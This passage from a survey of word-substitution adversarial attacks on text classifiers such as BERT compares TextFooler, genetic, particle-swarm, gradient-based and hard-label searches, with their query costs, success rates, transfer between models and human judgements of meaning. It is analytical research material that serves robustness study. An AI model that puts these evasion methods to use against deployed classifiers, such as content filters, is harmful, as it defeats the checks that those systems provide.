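2. Otherwise, carry this version over unchanged into the next generation.
3. Create 59 more versions. For each, draw two parents from the current population, with better odds for those with higher scores. Copy each word from one parent or the other at random, a step called crossover. Then apply Perturb to the result, which is the mutation.

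In the "terrible acting" review, one version might contain "horrific acting" and "youngsters", and another "horrifying choice" and "regarded". Crossover can produce a child with all four changes, and mutation may add a fifth. Crossover can thus combine swaps that have little effect separately, even if a greedy search would have rejected them.

To test whether keeping a population helps, Alzantot and colleagues applied Perturb greedily to a single version of each review. This search flipped only about half as many reviews as the genetic algorithm, and it changed 19% of the words on average, compared with 14.7%. But the genetic algorithm needs many queries. Each call to Perturb uses four, so a search that runs through all 20 generations can use nearly 5,000. Many versions recur, so Morris and colleagues were able to make the algorithm five times faster just by storing earlier results.

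According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), the language model removes 65% of the candidate words on average, whereas PWWS has no such filter. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack called GAversary. It uses up to four words on either side of a word to estimate a vector for the gap that word would leave. It then takes the words closest to that vector as candidates, without setting a minimum similarity in meaning or checking the part of speech. GAversary lowered accuracy further than the two attacks the paper compared it with, but changed nearly twice as many words.

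Particle swarm optimisation is another general-purpose method that works with a population. Each member moves partly towards the best position it has reached so far and partly towards the best one that any member has found. In an attack on text, a position is an edited version of the review, and moving towards another version means copying some of its words. Zang and colleagues introduced an attack of this kind in 2020.

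### Taking a swap back

Liu and colleagues wanted a search that could correct earlier poor substitutions without maintaining a population of candidate texts. Their local search starts from the unedited text. At each step, it tests every way to replace an original word, restore a replaced word, or swap one replacement for another. It makes the change that raises the wrong label's score the most, and stops when no single change raises that score.

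Liu and colleagues illustrate this with "I love this movie", where "like" and "favor" can replace "love", and "film" and "picture" can replace "movie". If the current version is "I like this movie", the search tries "film" and "picture" in place of "movie". It also tries restoring "love" and replacing "like" with "favor". If the search could only replace original words, it would be an ordinary greedy algorithm, and they found that this restricted version consistently flipped fewer labels. Their full search usually needed about a tenth as many queries as population-based searches.

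They also proved a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best possible one. If swaps always brought diminishing returns, and at least one word had more than two candidates, the search would reach at least half the highest attainable score for the wrong label. This does not guarantee a successful attack, because if the best combination scores 0.9, the search might reach only 0.45, which does not flip the label. For cases like their "cinema" example, where returns do not diminish, they give a more general bound that corrects for how far the classifier departs from diminishing returns. The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

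### Synonyms from a dictionary

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. This avoids candidates that merely occur in similar contexts, but a word with several senses has several sets of synonyms. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a review calls a film "funny as hell, yet strange". Replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed an LSTM's prediction from 96.72% positive to 74.78% negative. The shift is 4.5 in log-odds, more than thirteen times the average swap in the "terrible acting" review. WordNet does connect the two words, but "laughable" usually expresses contempt, so the change in prediction is somewhat reasonable. Hauser and colleagues found that PWWS often chooses replacements related to the original word in a sense that doesn't fit the passage.

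PWWS has a separate rule for names. It replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with another of the same type, choosing the most frequent one that appears only in texts with other labels. Ren and colleagues regard this as a slight change in meaning, though a review that names a different actor makes a different claim. This rule requires a labelled collection of texts in advance, so the version of PWWS in the software library TextAttack leaves it out. Results for "PWWS" may refer to either version.

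Particle swarm attacks usually take their candidates from HowNet, a dictionary that describes each word by its sememes, the smallest units of meaning its compilers distinguish. The attack can replace a word with any other that has the same sememes. In Liu and colleagues' example, "love" can become "like" or "favor". Words with the same sememes can still differ in strength, and "like" is fainter praise for a film than "love".

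### Words that a language model suggests

A masked language model proposes replacements for a word based on its sentence, whereas a dictionary lists the same synonyms everywhere. Using the sentence helps with grammar and with words that have several senses. BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan introduced in 2020, hides a word and uses BERT's 50 most likely fillers as candidates. BERT-Attack, from the same year, uses 48 suggestions from BERT. Both attacks go through the words in order of importance, as TextFooler does, and differ from it mainly in their candidates.

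This approach is weak because a word can fit its context and still reverse the meaning. In "The acting was ___ from start to finish", both "terrible" and "superb" fit, and the rest of the sentence gives no clue which one the reviewer wrote. An antonym usually has the same part of speech as the original word and appears in the same kinds of sentence, so it can rank among the most likely fillers. It also changes the classifier's score a lot, so a search for the largest drop tends to select it. A masked language model lacks the safeguard of counter-fitted embeddings, which push antonyms apart.

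BAE and BERT-Attack both use the Universal Sentence Encoder to check that the changed text is similar to the original. Hauser and colleagues report that BAE requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2 and may change up to 40% of the words. In a long text, a reversed adjective can pass even BAE's threshold. When Hauser and colleagues also required each new word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the old one in counter-fitted embeddings, BAE's success rate on short Yelp reviews fell from 31.5% to 0.41%. Nearly all its successes had therefore depended on words that were not close synonyms by this measure.

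CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, uses RoBERTa to fill in gaps in the text. According to Singh and colleagues, it can replace a word, insert a new one or merge words. Insertions and merges change the length of the text, so they aren't strictly word substitutions. They give the attack more ways to keep a sentence grammatical, since it can merge "very bad" into one word or add an adverb where no single synonym works. But an inserted word can also add something the reviewer never said.

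### Estimating every swap from one gradient

An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of a swap without submitting the edited text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues developed this method for single characters in *HotFlip* (2018), then adapted it to words.

Let J be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the correct label's score falls. A common choice is minus the logarithm of that score. Represent each position *i* in the review by a list with one entry for every word in the dictionary, where the entry for the word actually present is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing word *a* with word *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. To a first approximation, the loss changes by

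ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

The two terms are the rates at which the loss changes with the entries for *b* and *a*. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce these rates for every word at every position. For a review of 71 words and a dictionary of 10,000, the sizes in Papernot and colleagues' experiment, the two passes cover about 710,000 possible swaps. An attacker who could only submit texts would need a separate query to test each swap.

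The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two words, but the actual loss follows a curve. In the invented review, the negative label scores 0.690, so the loss initially rises by 0.310 per unit drop in the log-odds. Replacing "clumsy" with "awkward" lowers the log-odds by 0.6, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.310 × 0.6 = 0.186. The actual rise is 0.227. For "tedious" and "wearisome", the predicted rise is 0.155 and the actual rise is 0.183. Both estimates are too low, but they rank the swaps correctly, which is what the search needs. In a deep network, the loss can curve less regularly, so the ranking may be wrong.

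HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each change to limit this error. It also uses a beam search, which keeps the *b* most promising versions at each step instead of one. For a sequence of three changes, it adds three estimates, each computed on the text with the previous changes already made. A search of up to *r* changes needs on the order of *b* × *r* forward passes and as many backward passes, regardless of the dictionary's size.

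The formula has no term for meaning, so it could select "bad" as a replacement for "good". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to be the same part of speech and their vectors to have a cosine above 0.8. They also excluded stop words and different forms of the same word. With these constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps in a test set of sentences from film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. One sentence said that "enigma" was a good name for a film it called "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped its label.

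Tsai and colleagues instead used gradients to shift all the word vectors of a review by small amounts until the label flips, even though the shifted vectors don't correspond to real words. Their program records the nearest dictionary words along the way, then makes replacements at the positions where the shift was largest. In the review that began "as long as you go into this movie", it changed only "bad acting" to "worse acting" and an exclamation mark to "yes". The greedy version, which went through the review from the beginning, made most of its changes in the opening lines, whether or not those words contributed much to the label.

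### Working back from a heavily altered review

An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute importance scores. Hard-label attacks therefore begin by replacing randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips, however many replacements that takes. They then try to make the text more like the original while keeping the wrong label.

For the invented review, a random start might produce "A wearisome storyline and awkward dialogue, but a lovely soundtrack", which the classifier labels positive. The attacker then restores "plot". If "storyline" and "plot" carry the same weight, the label stays positive, so the attacker has removed an unnecessary change. Restoring "tedious" makes the label negative again, so "wearisome" has to stay. Restoring "clumsy" does the same, so "awkward" stays too. After three queries, the attacker has reduced three changes to two without seeing any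 scores.

Restoring words one at a time can get stuck, since a different set of replacements might need fewer changes or preserve the meaning better. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes four earlier attacks that search further. HLA uses a genetic algorithm, which takes many queries to maintain its population. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate gradients in the space of word vectors. HQA-Attack assesses the importance of each position and predicts a promising direction for its replacement, to avoid testing every synonym. Guo and colleagues argue that these methods are too greedy because they settle one position at a time and never return to it.

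Their own attack, LBA, samples combinations instead. It limits itself to the positions that still differ from the original after the random start and the first round of restoration. At each step it proposes a random synonym at one of them, then decides whether the proposal is worth a query. The decision adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. If x* is the current text and x′ the proposal, the acceptance rate is

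α = min(1, [π(x′) × g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) × g(x′ | x*)])

The function π is the product of two estimates. One measures how often changes at the chosen position have appeared in texts with the wrong label. The other measures quality as a weighted sum of how few words changed (50%), sentence similarity (25%), grammar (15%) and fluency (10%). The function g adjusts for differences in similarity between the two texts. LBA compares α with a random number, so it sometimes accepts a proposal that looks worse, which can get it out of a dead end. It sends only accepted proposals to the classifier. When one produces the wrong label, LBA tries once more to restore original words and updates its record of useful positions.

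Because the formula uses the exponential of the number of flips, a position with three more flips than another receives about twenty times its weight. Even so, using both estimates seems to help. In a test on MR, LBA changed 14.0% of the words with both estimates, 16.6% with quality alone and 19.6% with the record of flips alone.

Guo and colleagues gave each attack a fixed number of queries, including those for the random start. Against BERT, LBA changed fewer words than the best earlier hard-label attack at every query budget shown here.

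| Dataset and budget | LBA | Best of the four earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| MR, 150 queries | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| IMDB, 400 queries | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| IMDB, 1,000 queries | 3.7% | 8.8% |

The advantage is largest when few queries are allowed, and on short sentences most of it disappears when 150 queries are allowed. All five attacks used the same random start, so they flipped the same share of labels and differed only in how much of the original text they recovered.

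The starting point also explains why the hard-label attacks flipped 90.7% of the labels with 50 queries on MR while TextFooler flipped 13.7%, even though TextFooler could see the scores. TextFooler starts from a correctly labelled text and spends about 20 queries ranking words, so it often runs out before it reaches a flip. A hard-label attack that runs out of queries still has a mislabelled text, though many of its words may have changed. Swaps in the random start also have to preserve only the part of speech, whereas TextFooler rejects any swap that lowers sentence similarity too much.

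### The attacks side by side

TextAttack's developers advise against comparing complete attacks directly, because one may flip more labels than another through a better search, better candidates or looser constraints. The table lists these parts separately for the attacks that replace words one for one, including the replacement-only version of BAE. Most of these attacks also leave stop words unchanged.

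| Attack | Goal | Candidate words | Constraints | Search | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Wrong label | 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by importance | Scores |
| Genetic attack | Wrong label | 8 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word distance, fit with context, at most 20% of words changed | Genetic algorithm | Scores |
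| PWWS | Wrong label | WordNet synonyms and names of the same type | None further | Greedy, by saliency and best synonym | Scores |
| Particle swarm | Wrong label | Words with the same sememes | None further | Particle swarm | Scores |
| Local search | Highest score for a wrong label | Any source | Those of the attack it is part of | Replace, restore or exchange | Scores |
| BAE | Wrong label | 50 suggestions from BERT | Sentence similarity of at least 0.936 | Greedy, by importance | Scores |
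| BERT-Attack | Wrong label | 48 suggestions from BERT | Sentence similarity of at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | Greedy, by importance | Scores |
| HotFlip for words | Wrong label | The classifier's dictionary | Word similarity above 0.8, part of speech | Gradient estimates with beam search | White-box |
| LBA | Wrong label, with the text as close to the original as the budget allows | Synonyms | Part of speech | Random start, restoration, sampling | Labels only |

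## How often do the attacks succeed, and what decides the rate?

In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler, an attack that later papers still use as a baseline, on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. There was no limit on how many words it could change or queries it could send, but it had to follow its rules on similarity and part of speech.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
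|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MR | 78.0% | 2.8% | 96.4% | 14.3% | 123 |
| LSTM, MR | 80.7% | 3.1% | 96.2% | 14.9% | 126 |
| BERT, MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| CNN, IMDB | 89.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 524 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 |
| BERT, IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

The success rates follow from the two accuracies: for BERT on IMDB, 1 − 13.6 / 90.9 = 0.85.

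Jin and colleagues write that their successful attacks on IMDB changed ten words or fewer per review, but the average percentages they report work out to more than ten words for two of the three models. In a review of average length, 215 words, the CNN's 3.5% is about 8 words. The other two models' averages, 5.1% and 6.1%, are about 11 and 13 words. Some reviews must also have needed more changes than the average.

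### The target model

BERT was the hardest of the three to fool on both datasets, and on IMDB fooling it took about twice as many queries as fooling the CNN. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. Tests on MR by Singh and colleagues in 2026 provide a partial check. They compared their genetic attack, GAversary, with BAE and with A2T, a fast attack that ranks words by gradient and was intended for producing training examples. The success rates below are calculated from the model accuracies they report before and after each attack.

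| Attack | CNN | LSTM | BERT | Words changed (BERT) | Queries (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.4% | 50.5% | 29.1% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 64.1% | 68.0% | 56.7% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 92.4% | 91.0% | 76.8% | 20.7% | 133 |

BERT was again the hardest to fool. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than the CNN (77.9% against 76.8%), yet two of the three attacks flipped its predictions more often, so small differences in accuracy don't predict which model is harder to fool. BERT also differs from the other two in size and in its earlier training on large amounts of general text, so its accuracy may not be why it is harder to fool.

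The three attacks also have different rules about which swaps are allowed, and GAversary's are the loosest. One of its edits changed "cascade over the screen" to "cascade over per screen". Part of GAversary's lead over BAE probably comes from swaps that a stricter attack would have rejected.

### Choosing the right words

Ranking the words by importance accounts for most of TextFooler's success. When the attack picks the words to replace at random instead, BERT remains 68.3% accurate on MR, and the success rate is about 21% rather than 87%. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern on two other tasks. On AG News, where the classifier sorts news items into four topics, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 80.8% with random positions and to 12.5% with the ranking. On SNLI, where the model decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, accuracy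 was 59.2% with random positions and 4.0% with the ranking.

The random version was limited to the same share of changed words as the normal attack, so the comparison shows how much the ranking helps for a given amount of editing. An attacker who changed more words could flip more labels without the ranking.

### Length

A long review gives an attacker more places to edit, which helps most when the attacker may change only a fixed share of the words. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues flipped 97% of IMDB reviews but only 70% of SNLI pairs. On SNLI it could edit only the second sentence, which averages nine words, and could change at most 25% of those words, or two in a sentence of average length. Their simpler greedy search succeeded on 52% of the IMDB reviews and, within these limits, on none of the SNLI pairs. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks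 to length.

Without such a cap, length has a weaker effect. TextFooler flipped 95.8% of SNLI pairs against a different model, although those sentences were just as short. On film reviews, it succeeded slightly more often on long texts than on short ones against the CNN and the LSTM, but not against BERT, where it flipped 86.6% of single sentences and 85.0% of full reviews. It needed to change about 13 words in the full reviews, compared with three in the single sentences.

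Length also doesn't explain the differences between collections of long texts. BERT lost more accuracy on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, which average 152 words, than on IMDB. The success rate was 93.2% on Yelp but only 80.3% on a collection of real and fake news articles averaging 885 words. Jin and colleagues found it easy to turn a "real" label into "fake" but much harder to do the reverse, so in that case the direction of the change mattered more than the number of words available to change.

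### A better search or looser rules?

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB, succeeding 99.7% of the time compared with 97.0%, and changing 5.1% of the words instead of 14.7%. They took the genetic attack's figures from Alzantot and colleagues, who had attacked their own LSTM on reviews cut to 100 words and capped changes at 20% of the words. TextFooler worked on full-length reviews without a cap. It also accepted looser synonyms. According to Morris and colleagues, it required a similarity of at least 0.5 between the old word and the new one, while the genetic attack required 0.75.

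To separate the effect of the search from that of the constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences under identical constraints. They did this once with TextFooler's constraints and once with stricter ones, which they had tuned until human readers agreed on average that the edits kept the meaning.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
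|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

With equal constraints, the genetic search flipped more labels than the greedy search, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints. But the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries. Under the stricter constraints it needed over 160 times as many, and its advantage shrank to 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. The greedy search used fewer queries under the stricter constraints because it had few candidates to test. The genetic search presumably used more because it ran all its generations on the many sentences it could not flip.

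Switching between the two search methods changed the success rate by at most four points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by about eighty points. So when a new attack is claimed to be stronger, the first thing to check is whether it follows the same constraints as the old one.

A smaller experiment by Jin and colleagues supports this. When they removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter and kept its other rules, BERT's accuracy fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5% on MR, and to 11.2% instead of 13.6% on IMDB. The filter protects short texts more, probably because changing one word shifts the vector of a 20-word sentence more than that of a 200-word review.

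### How many queries the attacker can afford

An attack that needs a thousand queries may be impractical even if it nearly always works. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated from Google's prices for text analysis that 1,000 queries of 500 characters each would cost between 50 cents and a dollar. They add that a company running its own classifier might notice so many requests.

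Most attacks start afresh with each text and discard what the failed queries revealed. Li and Yang keep the queries and use them in two ways:

- They train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each word a weight, to predict which queries fooled the classifier. The attack ranks the words of the next text by these weights, so it doesn't have to delete each word in turn.
- Within a text, they record the direction in which the most effective swap so far moved the word's vector. For the next word, they test only those synonyms that lie in a similar direction from it.

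Adding the two methods to TextFooler's greedy search reduced the average number of queries against BERT on IMDB from 1,134 to 404, while BERT's accuracy after the attack stayed almost the same (13.4%). The learned ranking alone reduced the number to 430, so it accounts for most of the reduction.

Li and Yang say in their summary that the method cuts queries by a factor of 3 to 30. For the greedy search, the factor was 2.8 on IMDB and slightly below 2 on Yelp and AG News. The 30 comes from the genetic search, where the average fell from 6,493 queries to 212 and BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 45.7% to 13.6%. But Li and Yang took the results for the original genetic attack from an earlier paper, and their own version also used a population of about 5 and up to about 140 generations, so the learned ranking may explain only part of that improvement.

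Query counts also don't reliably indicate computing time. In the tests by Singh and colleagues against the CNN, GAversary sent more queries per sentence than BAE (92 compared with 59) but took 66 seconds to run, while BAE took 666. BAE has to run BERT to propose replacements, which is slow compared with querying a small target network.

Guo and colleagues instead stopped each attack after a fixed number of queries. The table shows their 2026 results against BERT on IMDB. The hard-label attacks appear in one column because their shared random start gives them all the same success rate.

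| Budget | TextFooler's success rate | Words TextFooler changed | Success rate of the hard-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 queries | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% |
| 700 queries | 66.0% | 4.5% | 88.8% |
| 1,000 queries | 75.0% | 5.4% | 93.3% |

TextFooler changed fewer words on average when it had fewer queries because the average left out failed attacks. With 400 queries, it could flip only the reviews that needed few changes, and the harder ones counted as failures. A low share of changed words can therefore accompany a low success rate, so readers need both numbers to judge the attack.

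### Attacks that change a single word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful attacks had replaced only one word. The journal *Expert Systems* published the study in 2025. To find out how far one word can go, they defined the flip capability κ of a word *w*. It is the share of correctly classified sentences in which putting *w* in place of some other word changes the label. A classifier's robustness ρ is one minus the average flip capability over its vocabulary V:

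ρ = 1 − (1 / |V|) × Σ κ(w)

Measuring κ exactly requires trying every word in the vocabulary at every position of every sentence. For a BERT classifier on MR, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, this took 115 hours on one graphics processor. The robustness was 83.8%, so an average word could flip about 16% of the sentences. For 95% of the words, the share was at least 12.4%. The top 0.1%, around thirty words, could each flip up to 49.4%.

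The substitutions behind these figures don't have to preserve meaning or fluency. Any word may replace any other, so "table" could replace "dull" in "a dull film". The sentence would then no longer contain a criticism, and a new label might be reasonable. Part of every word's flip capability probably comes from erasing the word that carried the opinion.

The paper's attack, SP-Attack, adds checks on meaning and fluency. It tries each of the 50 words with the highest estimated κ at every position, so a 20-word sentence gives 1,000 candidates. It submits these to the classifier in random order until 50 have flipped the label or none are left. Of those that flipped it, the attack returns the one with the best combined score for sentence similarity and fluency. The researchers counted any attack as successful only if the cosine similarity between the original and edited sentences was above 0.8.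 The table gives their results for BERT on MR. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Attack | Success rate | Successes that changed one word | Sentences flipped with one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 27.5% |
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| SP-Attack | 93.5% | 100% | 93.5% |

SP-Attack flipped the most labels, although it changed only one word per sentence. The replacement only has to keep the whole sentence similar to the original, so a word that isn't a synonym and doesn't fit can pass. Human raters gave 93% of the edited MR sentences their original label, which suggests that most of the flips were real errors by the classifier, but not that the edits kept the meaning.

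TextFooler's row is more informative about synonym attacks. Replacing one word with a close neighbour in counter-fitted embeddings could flip more than a third of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly. On AG News, only 17.0% of TextFooler's successes changed a single word, perhaps because a news item contains several words indicating its topic, while the verdict in a one-sentence review may depend on one adjective.

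SP-Attack also needs more access than TextFooler, because estimating κ efficiently requires the classifier's gradients, though only once. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues describe an insider who computes the list and leaks it to people who can only submit texts.

### Transfer to other models

Attacking a substitute model is useful only if the edited reviews also fool the real target. Jin and colleagues tested this by taking the edited IMDB reviews that had fooled one classifier and measuring how many the other two classified correctly.

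| Edited reviews made against | CNN's accuracy | LSTM's accuracy | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| LSTM | 74.9% | | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | |
| Original test reviews, for comparison | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.9% |

BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the edited reviews that fooled the CNN, close to its 90.9% accuracy on ordinary reviews. The comparison is rough because the CNN had classified all of these reviews correctly before they were edited, and BERT would probably have scored above 90.9% on the unedited versions. Even so, at most one in ten of these edits worked on BERT. Edits transferred best from the LSTM to the CNN, which mislabelled a quarter of the reviews.

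Jin and colleagues say that adversarial examples transfer moderately between models, and that those made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer better than the others. Their IMDB results give little support for the second claim. Examples made against BERT fooled the CNN less often than those made against the LSTM did, and they fooled the LSTM about as often as those made against the CNN did.

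Transfer was stronger on SNLI, where the models' accuracy on each other's examples ranged from 49.4% to 67.7%. Transfer on reviews may be weak partly because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips. The edited review then lies just past the attacked model's decision boundary, so a second model with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. An attack that kept pushing the score after the flip might transfer better, but it would change more words.

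### The same attack in different papers

The studies from 2025 and 2026 still use BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, encoders that were all released by 2019. The results therefore show what newer attacks achieve against them, but provide little evidence about encoders developed since. They can still be used to compare one attack across several test set-ups. All the figures below are for TextFooler's search against a BERT classifier on MR.

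| Source | Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler's constraints, in the library TextAttack | 91.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | Original experiment | 86.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | At most 150 queries | 73.2% |
| Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues | Sentence similarity above 0.8 | 72.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | At most 100 queries | 51.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | At most 50 queries | 13.7% |
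| Morris and colleagues | Stricter similarity thresholds and a grammar check | 10.6% |

The papers used different BERT classifiers and different samples of sentences, which may explain the difference of a few points between the top two rows. The larger gaps come from limits on similarity and on queries. In the original experiment, the average similarity between an MR sentence and its edited version was only 0.65, so a minimum of 0.8 would have ruled out many of the successes. Rates are low under small query budgets because TextFooler uses queries to rank words before it replaces any.

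## Does the edited review still say the same thing to a human reader?

Readers usually give a review edited by TextFooler the same label as the original, but they are much less sure that the new words mean the same as the old ones. The attack's success rate therefore hardly falls if an edit only has to leave the original opinion recognisable. But when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until readers agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, the success rate on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

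TextFooler changed only one word in the "dullest movies" review, replacing "dullest" with "neatest", and readers still clearly took it for a bad review. The edited sentence now sounds like praise, but elsewhere the reviewer recommends the film to people who have trouble sleeping and signs off to finish a nap. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked readers to rate the sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The original averaged 1.9 and the edited version 1.0. Each text had only three or four raters on average, so the difference may be chance.

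### Do readers choose the same label?

Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 reviews that their genetic attack had edited, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers did not label the unedited reviews for comparison, so ordinary misreading may account for some of the other 7.7%.

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to edit 100 sentences from the MR movie-review dataset to fool an LSTM classifier. They then shuffled the edited and original versions together and had two native English speakers label the sentiment of each. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. Both judges had a university-level education and had passed a trial round, but two people are a small sample of readers.

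Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a much larger test, with 378 participants and nine attacks, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They attacked DistilBERT classifiers trained on MR, IMDB and Yelp, using only texts of up to 50 words. Each participant labelled five edited texts and five originals, one at a time, and never saw both versions of the same text. Participants chose the correct label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the edited texts.

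The table gives the results for seven of the attacks and two other ratings from the same study. The genetic attack is a faster version of the one by Alzantot and colleagues.

| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of computer editing | Meaning preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
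| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

TextFooler's result is close enough to the originals' that the difference could be due to chance. The same is true of the genetic attack and of the two attacks left out of the table, which scored 87.5% and 86.8%. Readers of texts edited by BAE or CLARE did little better than random guessing. Both attacks take their replacements from a masked language model, so they lack the safeguard against antonyms that TextFooler and the genetic attack get from counter-fitted embeddings.

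Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the edited texts in a different class from the original. But readers also mislabelled 11.22% of the unedited texts, so the edits probably account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

BAE did better on longer texts. In the study by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, readers recognised the original sentiment in 82% of the full-length IMDB reviews with which BAE had fooled a RoBERTa classifier. The figures were 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack and 82% for a particle swarm attack. The verdict usually appears more than once in a long review, so one reversed adjective is less likely to mislead a reader. The scores are also a little higher because the researchers left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, presumably the most ambiguous ones.

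### When people make the edits

People might find better substitutions than attack programs, which don't really understand what a sentence means. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested this with the 43 crowdworkers who attacked RoBERTa through the web interface. After some practice, each worker received four IMDB reviews, with instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. Two submissions failed for technical reasons, which left 170 reviews.

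The workers flipped the label on 48.8% of the reviews. They had flipped 86% in an earlier practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar, so the rules made the task much harder. The four reviews took 111 minutes on average, although the researchers had expected the session to take less than an hour. Some academic researchers in language processing also tried the task and succeeded less often than the crowdworkers.

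A separate group of readers then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. Only 58% of the edits that fooled the classifier kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that didn't. In many of the apparent successes, the worker had changed the reviewer's opinion and the classifier had correctly labeled the new one. Workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of reviews, but they did so without changing the sentiment for human readers on only about 28% (48.8% × 58%).

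The same calculation for TextFooler gives 92%, because it flipped 99.4% of the same reviews and 93% of those edits kept the sentiment. But TextFooler sent an average of 515 queries for each successful edit that kept the sentiment, while the workers sent 10.9, so its result doesn't show that it understands synonyms better than people do. A program can try hundreds of mild replacements until a few happen to work, whereas a person who gets tired after fifteen attempts may settle for a stronger word. Among the successful edits that kept the sentiment, those made by people did not differ significantly in naturalness from those made by any of the four programs.

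### Do readers think the meaning is the same?

Alzantot and colleagues also asked their volunteers to rate 100 pairs of original and edited reviews from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, only slightly on the similar side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though the researchers took it to mean that readers perceived only a small difference.

Morris and colleagues object to asking people how similar two passages are, because passages that share nearly all their words look similar even when one changed word reverses the point. The question therefore favours attacks that make few changes. Instead, they showed crowdworkers the original and edited text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning," on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly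 agree). Ten people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs for each combination of attack and dataset.

TextFooler averaged 3.28, a little above "not sure", and the genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues had proposed 4, "agree", as the minimum for an attack that preserves meaning. The ten judges often disagreed. On average, only about half chose the most popular answer, so these scores combine edits that most people accepted with edits that most rejected.

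The genetic attack scored below TextFooler in this study and above it in the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The share of words changed may explain the difference. On IMDB, the genetic attack had to change more than twice the share of words that TextFooler did. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts with up to 40% of the words changed for most attacks, but capped the genetic attack at 20%. They found that ratings for meaning fell as the share of changed words rose, although the share did not affect how often readers chose the correct label.

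Morris and colleagues also printed ten randomly chosen attempts by TextFooler against BERT on MR. Nine succeeded, including the five that these phrases come from.

| Original phrase | Edited phrase | BERT's label before and after |
|---|---|---|
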